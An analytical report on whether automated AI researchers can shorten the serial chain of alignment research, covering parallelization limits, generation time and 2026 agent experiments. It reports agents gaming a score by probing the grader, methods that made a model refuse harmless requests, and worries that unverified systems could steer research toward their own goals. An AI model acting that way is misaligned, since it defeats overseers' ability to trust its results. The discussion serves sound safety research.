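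Trammell thinks the equation fails for very large numbers of researchers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the research inputs a field has and the inputs that its "parallelization technology" lets it divide, coordinate and recombine. One of his examples of such technology is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents that share a project.

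The limit resembles W/S, the headcount beyond which extra people barely help (40 in Soares's toy example). Unlike W/S, Trammell's limit rises as tools improve, so he distinguishes three cases by how fast it rises.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The same explosion as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
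| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, without endless acceleration |

Researchers in a field might not notice the limit for a while. Suppose that with its present tools the field could use a thousand times as many researchers as it has, and that better tools double this number every six months. Suppose also that the number of copies doubles every month. For the first year the field can use every copy, and its effective effort rises about 4,000-fold. It then reaches the limit, and its effort doubles only every six months. Effort therefore rises fourfold in the second year, whereas extrapolating from the first year would predict another 4,000-fold rise.

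### Experiments and coordination

Trammell names two reasons why AI research cannot run entirely in parallel. One is the serial depth of experiments, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to finish each one sooner. This makes copies much easier to buy than speed. A laboratory also could not skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

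The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. A million of them are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Automated researchers have a big advantage in coordinating because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers a field can use. A reader who recommended his paper went further and expected agents that learn continually and exchange complex internal states to mostly remove this bottleneck. On this view, the lasting bottleneck is the serial depth of experiments.

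Soares thought each rethinking of a field's concepts had to wait for a new generation of researchers who had not yet grown attached to the old ones. Automated researchers could shorten that wait by skipping human education, since a laboratory can copy a trained model in minutes. But copies with identical training are all biased toward the same concepts. To get the benefit of a new generation, a laboratory might have to train a model on different material, which takes months but is still far quicker than educating a physicist.

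Trammell regards the strength of these constraints as an empirical question that people have barely studied, and suggests measuring it with growing populations of agents. He does not claim that the constraints will prevent or even delay an explosion. He also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Copies may develop better judgement much faster than people do, and they presumably won't leave to found competitors.

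### The time one round takes

Ord reached a related conclusion by considering how long the feedback loop takes. He defines the generation time as the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If each round takes three months, two years contain eight rounds, no matter how much each round achieves. Ord proves that an AI's abilities can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough.

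He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over doubling computer speeds, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are now twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the computers are infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because chips take time to manufacture. After the same four years, the researchers have completed only six doublings, and the computers are 64 times their original speed.

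Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping. He suggests that companies report their generation times, at least for the main training stages.

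The same limit could apply to alignment. Belrose objected to a pause because she thought researchers need stronger models to learn anything. If each step has to wait for a newly trained model, it takes at least one generation time, so a ten-step chain with a generation time of four months takes at least 40 months.

### How forecasters count copies and speed

The clearest attempt to compare the effects is *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland on the AI Futures Project's blog. It compares imaginary companies that have the same total computing power but different amounts of staff time.

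A thought experiment compares three future AI companies over one year. The first is an ordinary company. The second, "SlowCorp", has employees who work 50 times slower, so it effectively has one week. It also has a fifth as many people, and its best people are less capable. The third, "AutomatedCorp", has many automated researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, which gives it the equivalent of 50 years. On this argument, anyone who expects SlowCorp to make much less progress than the ordinary company should expect AutomatedCorp to make correspondingly more. Little should be expected from automation if SlowCorp would do about as well as the ordinary company because computing power is what counts.

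Most people will probably feel that SlowCorp's week is not enough. A team that needs a week to think about each result completes one step at SlowCorp, about 50 at the ordinary company and 2,600 at AutomatedCorp.

But a slowdown can hurt a project more than an equal speedup helps it, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss asymmetries that might break the correspondence. One follows from Amdahl's law. Suppose 30% of a project's time goes on experiments that always take equally long. Making the staff 50 times slower would make the project take about 35 times as long, while making them 50 times faster would speed it up by a factor of only 3.2. So someone can be sure that SlowCorp would fail and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

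The thought experiment sets that kind of waiting aside. Taken literally, it would let AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years on one training run with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In reality, the company would have to fit the same computation into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the run can be split across that many well enough. Readers therefore have to ignore the advantage of the longer run. If they do, the thought experiment is a good way to think about the value of staff who think faster, but it leaves out the first of Trammell's bottlenecks.

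Speed usually counts for much more than copies in calculations of this sort. One commenter on the essay calculated that with a stepping-on-toes exponent of 0.4, a strong penalty, having 50 times as many workers is worth only about a fivefold increase in speed, far less than making the workers 50 times faster. A reader of the discussion thought that people were mostly trading intuitions about whether the graph of research tasks is deep and narrow, so that faster workers hardly help, or wide, with ways round any slow task. The reader suggested using toy models of the graph instead. Graham's scheduling result is such a model, and in it the relative value of copies and speed depends on the ratio of W to S.

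The AI Futures Project's forecasting model also has a term for "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try. This lets the model represent improvements in judgement, which shorten a chain of research steps by avoiding failed attempts. Counting copies alone would not capture this effect.

Other models combine quality and quantity in one measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by a power of their capability, as scored by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With the exponents they quote, one more point on the index is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. This may be a reasonable way to estimate the total amount of research, but it is misleading as a way to estimate how long a chain of insights takes. A more capable researcher may find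 the next insight sooner, while a third more copies of the old one may not speed it up at all.

### Human review as a step in the chain

Some steps may stay slow because people insist on checking them. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models of how people and AI will work together. In the additive model, people do some of the research, AI does more, and alignment succeeds if the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, human experts become managers of AI researchers, and the experts' ability to direct and judge the AI's work increasingly limits progress.

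If AI does 99% of the work and human and AI contributions add, doubling the human contribution raises the total by 1%, whereas if they multiply, it doubles the total. People who expect contributions to add therefore have little reason to do research now, while those who expect them to multiply have a strong reason to learn as much as they can before crunch time. One commenter, whose experience supports the multiplicative view, found language models useful only on questions they could almost answer already, because otherwise they could not tell a good answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first.

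The post describes oversight as a shortage of capacity, which more supervisors could relieve. Oversight can also add serial time, if each step has to wait for review of the previous one. Suppose a 25-year chain has 50 steps, each with four months of research followed by two months of human review. Researchers who work 50 times as fast would finish the research for each step in about two and a half days, but the review would still take two months. The chain would take about 8.7 years, nearly all of it human review.

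The AI could carry on without waiting. By the time people had reviewed the first step, it would have completed about 25 more, or half of the chain. If the reviewers then found a mistake in the first step, everything built on it might be worthless. In most fields that would only waste effort, but in alignment research the systems that carried out those 25 steps may have aims nobody has verified. Several people at the CSET workshop worried that such systems could steer automated research towards their own goals.

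The usual reply is that oversight can itself be automated. A commenter on the post expected that developing better ways to oversee AI systems would help more than doing research on a problem oneself in order to supervise the systems that work on it later. The oversight methods included monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal activity, formal verification, and debates between models. The commenter doubted that a shortage of knowledgeable supervisors would last very long, and thought the more serious obstacle would be that nobody dares to use the most powerful models without better oversight. Improvements in oversight also help with everyone's research at once.

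In the example above, automated reviewers that work ten times as fast as people would cut each review to six days and the whole chain to about 1.2 years. But people first have to build reviewers they can trust, which is alignment research with its own chain of steps. On these numbers, building the reviewers first saves time if it takes less than seven and a half years.

A second participant doubted that better oversight methods would show when it is safe to use a stronger model. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 99% to 0.0001%. The participant argued that even if the experts came to agree, their numbers would have no scientific basis without fundamental progress, which is the research that people were supposed to leave for later. The commenter answered that the safety team faces a much narrower question. It considers one model, used in one way and already tested thoroughly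 by its developers, and only has to judge whether a new plan is more worrying than the old one. That seems right when the plans are similar, but it is less reassuring when the new model is much more capable than any the team has seen.

The commenter also recommended using the time before crunch time to work on problems that will be hard for AI to speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy. Amdahl's law supports this. In the chain with 7.5 slow years, suppose people have five years before automated researchers with tenfold speed arrive. If they can spend those years on the slow part, they save five years later, compared with six months if they spend them on the part that automation will speed up. So the claim that present work is marginal may be true of much of it but not of work on the slow part. Some slow steps will have to wait for others, and it is not always clear in advance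 which ones.

### What holds automated research back at present

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up a field, whether cancer drugs or software, depends mainly on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a formula for the strongest possible bottleneck effect, when AI labour is unlimited but some tasks still need people:

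ceiling = P / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

P is the number of human researchers, and a is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. At σ = 0 it can't make up for any of the shortage, and if AI does 70% of tasks, total research is at most 3.3 times what people could do alone. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when 30% of the work is not sped up. At σ = 0.5 the limit rises to 11 times. If AI does 90% of tasks, the limits are 10 times at σ = 0 and 100 times at σ = 0.5.

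So people who agree about what AI can do may still expect very different gains from it, and we can't tell from the data which of them is right. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research experiments, and call its findings inconclusive.

They list five possible bottlenecks: human labour, where AI still lacks research taste; computing power for experiments; computing power for running the AI researchers; data; and computing power for training. Running more copies takes chips that the laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share it used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies evidently find the copies valuable, but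 at some point adding more must stop being worthwhile, because researchers can't run experiments without chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, when AI gave little or no measurable boost, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold but probably rising. The calculation covers total research effort in AI development, so passing 15% would not show that a chain of alignment insights had become shorter.

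The workshop report adds that research in many fields requires serial experimentation, because even the best experts cannot reason their way to an answer and have to use the result of one experiment to design the next. Simulations and automated laboratories may help, though Toner and colleagues say it is not yet clear how well these will work in different fields. Some participants expected AI to take over the remaining human tasks one by one, while others thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. If the second group is right, the slow share of the chain could stay at 30% even as AI learns to do every task now in it.

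The report found that evidence may not resolve such disagreements in advance. If AI automates another set of tasks, optimists see faster progress towards automating the rest, while sceptics conclude that the easy tasks went first. Both views can explain the data until a bottleneck either stops progress or fails to appear.

### The deadline moves too

Automated researchers also work on making AI more capable, so they shorten the time available as well as the time needed. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of serial work and dangerous AI is 26 years away, as in Soares's example. If researchers on both sides become ten times as fast, but 30% of the work on each side doesn't speed up, alignment takes 9.25 years and dangerous AI arrives after 9.6. Alignment still finishes first, but its margin shrinks from a year to about four months. If only 10% of the capabilities work doesn't speed up, dangerous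 AI arrives after 4.9 years, and alignment finishes more than four years late despite going 2.7 times as fast as before.

The share of work that stays slow is probably larger for alignment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently. Alignment researchers often have trouble telling whether a method has worked, particularly if a model might behave well only during tests. Ord also thinks AI that speeds up its own development would probably accelerate the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, including technical safety research.

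A company could respond by giving alignment researchers more of its automated labour. This would help if they are short of researcher-years. If they are waiting for experiments or human review, extra copies won't speed them up, and the company would have to slow down its capabilities work instead. Anthropic's planned 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety work, would slightly slow capabilities work and slightly increase the share of automated labour that goes to safety.

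## What experiments with automated alignment researchers show

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which teams of AI agents did alignment research almost on their own. In both, the agents scored higher than human researchers. They might have done so because they put in more labour, finished each step sooner, or worked on problems that took few steps. If extra labour explains the higher scores, we can infer little from the results about how quickly agents could get through a long chain of insights.

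### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small language model labels examples, and a larger model learns from the labels. The small model makes mistakes, so the agents had to find a training method that brings out what the larger model can do instead of teaching it to copy those mistakes. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat replies people would prefer.

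The score measures how much of the performance gap between the models a method recovers. It is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings and code with one another. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

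The agents took five days and the two people took seven, so the agents saved little calendar time. But they used 800 agent-hours of labour, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

Each agent worked for about 89 hours. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent that spent no time thinking between runs could have done at least 44 or so in a row. The two people could have fitted 84 two-hour runs into their week, but only by starting a new one every two hours, day and night. The agents also began with the humans' code for the existing methods, so their five days came on top of the humans' seven.

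The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94. It worked less well on programming, but its score of 0.47 was still twice the human score. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. This second method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so it wasn't the agents' best, although Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls it the most effective.

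The researchers suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence against the other methods. But someone would still have to find out what went wrong and try again on the larger model, where each attempt probably takes longer.

### Thousands of agents for a few hours

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. They think a shortage of researchers holds alignment back, because promising directions far outnumber the people available to pursue them.

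Two thousand agents would supply 800 hours of labour in 24 minutes. But if a training run takes two hours, none of them would have a result by then. In an eight-hour day they could do four such runs in a row, whereas the nine agents had time for 44 in their 800 combined hours. The claim therefore holds for this problem only if four rounds of trial and error are enough when thousands of agents pool their results after each round.

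The experiment cannot settle that, because the team size was always nine. It does show that the chain that led from the existing methods to 0.97 took at most five days. If that chain consisted of ten two-hour runs, for instance, the serial time was 20 hours, and the project could have used at most about 40 agents well (800 hours of labour divided by 20).

An observation the researchers made during development suggests that running experiments in consecutive rounds matters. They had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which is roughly what a project with no time for consecutive runs would have to do. This worked much worse than letting agents think of ideas as results came in. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and an agent following the results would have dropped them sooner. The researchers did not check this at full scale, but it is what one would expect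 if the good later ideas depended on earlier experiments.

Thousands of agents would also need thousands of different things to try. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent on one team its own vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents on the other team chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human score. Trammell expects this lack of variety from copies of one model. People can easily write nine directions by hand, but it is less clear how to find two thousand.

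Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for poor research taste. That could well be true where a good method is one step from what people already know, but less so where the method depends on several earlier ideas.

### Ten failures and thirty attempts in a row

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used shorter experiments and more problems. It covered ten common failures of language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got its scores on several benchmarks and shared the result with the other four.

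The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. All ten methods also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The ten teams each tried between 44 and 221 methods. With five agents per team, that is about 9 to 44 consecutive attempts per agent, and between 30 and 42 for eight of the teams. The agents could build on one another's code, but this does not lengthen the chain of consecutive attempts, because an attempt has to finish before any agent can build on its result.

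The human comparison involved 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to work out each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On the four failures where a human idea had improved the model without harming its general abilities, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

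The humans, however, could not see results or revise their work, so they made 30 separate one-step attempts, while most agents could learn from 30 or more attempts. The agents also had more labour, up to 1,680 hours on those seven failures compared with at most 240 for the humans. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that the best of about 150 noisy scores will look better than it is. Their result is probably better evidence for the value of feedback than for the value of the agents' ideas.

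On average, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. For a team that tried 160 methods, that is about eight attempts per agent, and each agent's remaining 24 or so attempts brought the last 20%. These problems seem to have needed only a short chain of successive attempts, at least to get as far as the agents did.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In around 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had received the company's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is a much better result on a production-grade model than the one in April, though the audit covers only the failures the agent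 was trying to fix.

### Whether sharing results or adding agents helped

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing how the agents' work combined by repeating the sycophancy experiment with parts of the system removed. Without the forum, the five agents could not see one another's results.

| Version of the system | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
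| No internet, but a literature review written beforehand | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

The experiment leaves open whether sharing through the forum helped. Agents seemed to do about six percentage points better with the forum, which would fit a chain of improvements passed from agent to agent. But they also seemed to do six points better without the internet, and it is hard to see why losing it would help. Each result in the table comes from one run, and when the researchers repeated a version, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table.

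They did not vary the number of agents on a given problem either. Other experiments in the study used teams of eight and twelve agents, but with different models or a different way of scoring, so we can't tell what the extra agents added.

The two Anthropic studies have conflicting results on variety. In the August study, some of the teams working on jailbreaks started with five different human ideas, one for each agent. Their early attempts were more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent, and they finished no higher than teams that started with one idea or none. This is firmer evidence than the April comparison because it used seven runs of each kind of team rather than one. However, the tasks differ, and a vague direction may leave an agent more freedom than a finished proposal.

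The longest runs in the August study suggest that adding labour or time can stop helping. Twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method with 80 hours left, and the 112 submissions that followed were no better. The agents did find methods with higher scores, but these made the model refuse harmless requests. In those last 80 hours, twelve agents can do up to 960 hours of work, more than the whole April experiment used. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents had reached a limit. Further progress may need a kind of idea that the agents weren't trying, and more agents or another week might not produce it.

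### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the AI and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

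Both graders rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were close to those the human researchers had started with. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and gave up on them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

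The agents had enough calendar time and labour. They spent less than half of their budget for running the AI, and a 24-hour extension changed little. They also had feedback from AI reviewers, who read successive drafts and found many of the faults that human graders later named. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They revised repeatedly without getting closer to an answer, so a count of consecutive attempts can greatly overstate how far a chain of work has advanced.

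More copies might still have helped, although Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three failures in a row would happen about half the time even if each run had a one in five chance of success, and ten such runs would probably produce at least one good paper. Somebody would then have to recognise it, and nobody knows whether the agents' own reviewer, which correctly rejected every draft, would accept a good one.

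The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They also had their own answers to the questions and are among the co-authors of the evaluation. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Even so, the agents did not get through the first few steps of projects that had taken people months, and those projects produced ordinary conference papers, which are much less ambitious than rethinking the field's concepts.

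### Proofs that a computer can check

Soares took his examples of serial work from mathematics and physics, where AI has since made its most surprising progress. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of new results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some of the problems had occupied mathematicians for years. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 of his own problems among them and wept, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

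Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions state the same problems as the originals. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

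Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the formalized share was still about 42% in late November. The article quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

If most of these results hold up, they weaken the argument from mathematics. A few hours of computing replaced work people expected to take years. It's unclear whether the model went through the same steps faster or found a way with fewer steps, but the serial time fell in either case.

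A month earlier, OpenAI had used many more copies on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It announced a solution after e15's roughly ten thousand cooperating agents had worked for about 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they supplied about a hundred years of labour in less than four days. The chain of steps from what was already known to the proof took no more than about 88 hours at the agents' speed. It is unclear how much was already known. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

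The proof also has a Lean version, but that version doesn't match the written paper. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A later result shows more clearly that this approach suits problems whose solutions can be checked without being fully understood. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted it two weeks later, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page text.

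The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that with "ten Balabans" the work would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem lacked researchers, and it looked serially deep because only one person was working on it. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem concerns the masses of particles. There are no earlier techniques to build on for that part, and Witten guesses that a solution is pretty far off.

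Soares may be underestimating the models. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share a framework built on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that AI is starting to produce general tools as well as separate proofs. Three independent computer programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but no full review by human experts had appeared when the article came out. If the framework is as new and useful as it sounds, it would be the best evidence so far that AI can do some of the conceptual work Soares had in mind.

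### Short loops, long chains and ways of checking

The experiments cover different kinds of work.

| Work | How the agents could tell whether a step had worked | Kind of work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A score after each run of under two hours | Short, scorable loops | 0.97 against 0.23 for humans, with no clear gain in production |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks after about 30 minutes of training | Short, scorable loops | 26% to 96% of the gap closed |
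| Kirgis and colleagues | Comments from AI reviewers | Open-ended questions that took people months | Both papers rejected |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Logic, which Lean can check | Proofs of stated problems, some of them long | 42% formalized, three withdrawn |

None of these projects required agents to rebuild the basic concepts of a field, which is the work Soares thought would take longest. The mathematical proofs come closest in the length of their reasoning, since a 1,147-page proof must contain many steps that depend on earlier ones. Agents seem to manage long chains of steps when they can check each one. In the Kirgis study, they failed at much shorter chains because they could not tell which direction was worth pursuing. For alignment, the number of steps may therefore matter less than how many of them anyone can check.

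Even when a failure can be measured, the test has to be well designed. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On one of two related benchmarks it closed 2%, and on the other it made the model worse. Agents also cheat, as some did in April when they worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. People had to notice this and repair the test. Wen and colleagues now expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

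The loops may also get slower. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may show up only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them. If one attempt took a week, the 32 consecutive attempts of a typical agent in their study would take more than seven months, however many agents worked in parallel. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

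Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly because a general solution might help people judge research that has no score. If a weak supervisor can reliably bring out what a stronger model knows, people could train agents to do that judging. Experiments with quick feedback would then have produced a tool for checking research that takes many dependent steps. The April methods are not good enough for that yet. The best one recovered less than half of the gap when transferred from chat to programming, where right answers are still fairly easy to tell from wrong ones.

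## Whether the length of the chain can be measured or shortened

People who disagree about how long alignment will take mostly disagree about its serial depth, which nobody has measured. Researchers have tried to measure chains of dependent discoveries in other fields, such as vaccines and mathematics. They measure the depth of the route a field took, which may be much greater than the least depth the problem required.

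Suppose a field reached a result through twelve discoveries, each of which used the one before. Another approach might have needed only six. The history of a solved problem can therefore set an upper limit on its depth but not a lower one, which would require ruling out every route nobody tried. Soares's examples from mathematics and physics have this weakness, since they show that people took many years to solve certain problems but not that the problems required that much time.

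A new solution can lower the upper limit on the number of serial steps a problem requires. If an AI system proves in six steps what took people twelve, the problem never needed more than six. An unsolved problem like alignment has no complete solution whose steps can be counted.

### Longest paths in citation networks

A paper can normally cite only older work, so a citation network has almost no loops, and any two papers connected by citations have a longest path between them. The shortest path is less useful because a paper can cite much older work directly. *Longest Path in the Price Model* (2019) cites Price's original paper, so the shortest path between them is one step, however much work came in between.

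Ho, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Order in Innovation*, used longest paths to study eight vaccines. For each vaccine, they started from the regulator's approval document, collected the papers, patents and clinical trials behind it, and followed the references for three rounds. The eight networks contain about 440,000 documents and more than three million citations. They calculated each document's criticality, which is the number of steps in the network's longest path minus the number in the longest path through that document. Documents on a longest path therefore have a criticality of zero.

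In the network for Moderna's COVID vaccine, the longest paths run from basic research on modified RNA, through ways of delivering it and early attempts at influenza vaccines, to the clinical trials and approval, which is a plausible history. Ho and colleagues also checked their method against expert literature reviews. In the BioNTech network, documents that the reviews cited had a median criticality of 0.14, as a fraction of the longest path, compared with 0.50 for the other documents.

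They also compared the steps with calendar time. For a smallpox vaccine, each step between early papers on the longest paths took from 50 to 1,300 days, while later steps took about a year. If alignment is similar, multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step could give a very rough estimate of the calendar time needed.

A long citation path does not show that each paper needed the one before. Ho and colleagues mention evidence that authors may have copied more than 70% of their references from other papers' bibliographies. They compare the longest path to the critical path in a project plan, but the steps on a critical path have to wait for each other, as a roof has to wait for the walls, while a citation only shows that one document came first and a later one mentioned it. A laboratory that splits one study into three papers, each citing the last, adds two steps without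 making the problem deeper. Even if authors picked their references at random, a large enough network would contain long paths.

*A Geometric Principle for Path Selection in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) recommends measuring the longest path for innovations that develop through many small advances, each of which contributes to the result. Using this measure for alignment also assumes that alignment will develop that way, which is part of what people disagree about.

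*Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (2009) measured the shortest citation paths in a large collection of computer science papers and found an average of 7.6 steps and a maximum of 32. The longest path in that collection must therefore have at least 32 steps, but this doesn't show that any problem in computer science needed 32 insights in a row.

### Dependencies in formal mathematics

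Formal mathematics avoids the problem of idle citations, because Lean records every earlier result that a proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures of depth to the largest library of mathematics in Lean, which has 308,129 theorems and definitions in 7,563 files. *FormaTheoria* (2026) did the same for two theorems about finite groups.

| What is measured | What counts as a step | Longest chain |
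|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | One file imports another | 153 |
| Mathlib | One theorem or definition uses another | 84 |
| Mathlib | One naming category draws on another | 8 |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | One theorem or definition uses another | 430 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem | One theorem or definition uses another | 458 |

The same library has a depth of 153, 84 or 8, depending on what counts as a step. It is deeper when measured in files because importing a file brings in all its contents and everything it imports. The median file uses only 1.6% of what it imports, so most of the 153 layers may reflect how people arranged the files rather than what the mathematics requires.

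The two group theorems are about five times as deep as the library, even though the steps are nominally of the same kind. Their proofs are famously long, but depth also depends on how finely the people or programs writing a formal proof divide it. Walter Feit and John Thompson published their theorem in 1963 in a single paper of about 250 pages. If they wrote most of a 430-step chain within a few years, a typical step took days. Soares's three rounds of rebuilding a field's concepts would be a much shorter chain, but he thinks 25 years would be fast for it.

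Li and colleagues also report that the critical path for rebuilding the library goes through 161 files, with a parallelism ratio of 22.4. If this is the usual ratio of total work to longest chain (W/S), using many more than 22 computers would hardly speed up the rebuild. Nobody can calculate this ratio for alignment, because that would require a complete list of the tasks.

Even a perfect record of one proof does not show whether a shallower proof exists. About 44% of the dependencies in Mathlib come only from the proofs, not from the theorem statements, and different proofs might not need them. *Compression is all you need* (2026), another study of Mathlib, points out that Lean's rules and contributors' choices partly shape the library's structure. Li and colleagues end by asking whether the pattern of dependencies is a property of mathematics itself or of the way people currently produce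 it.

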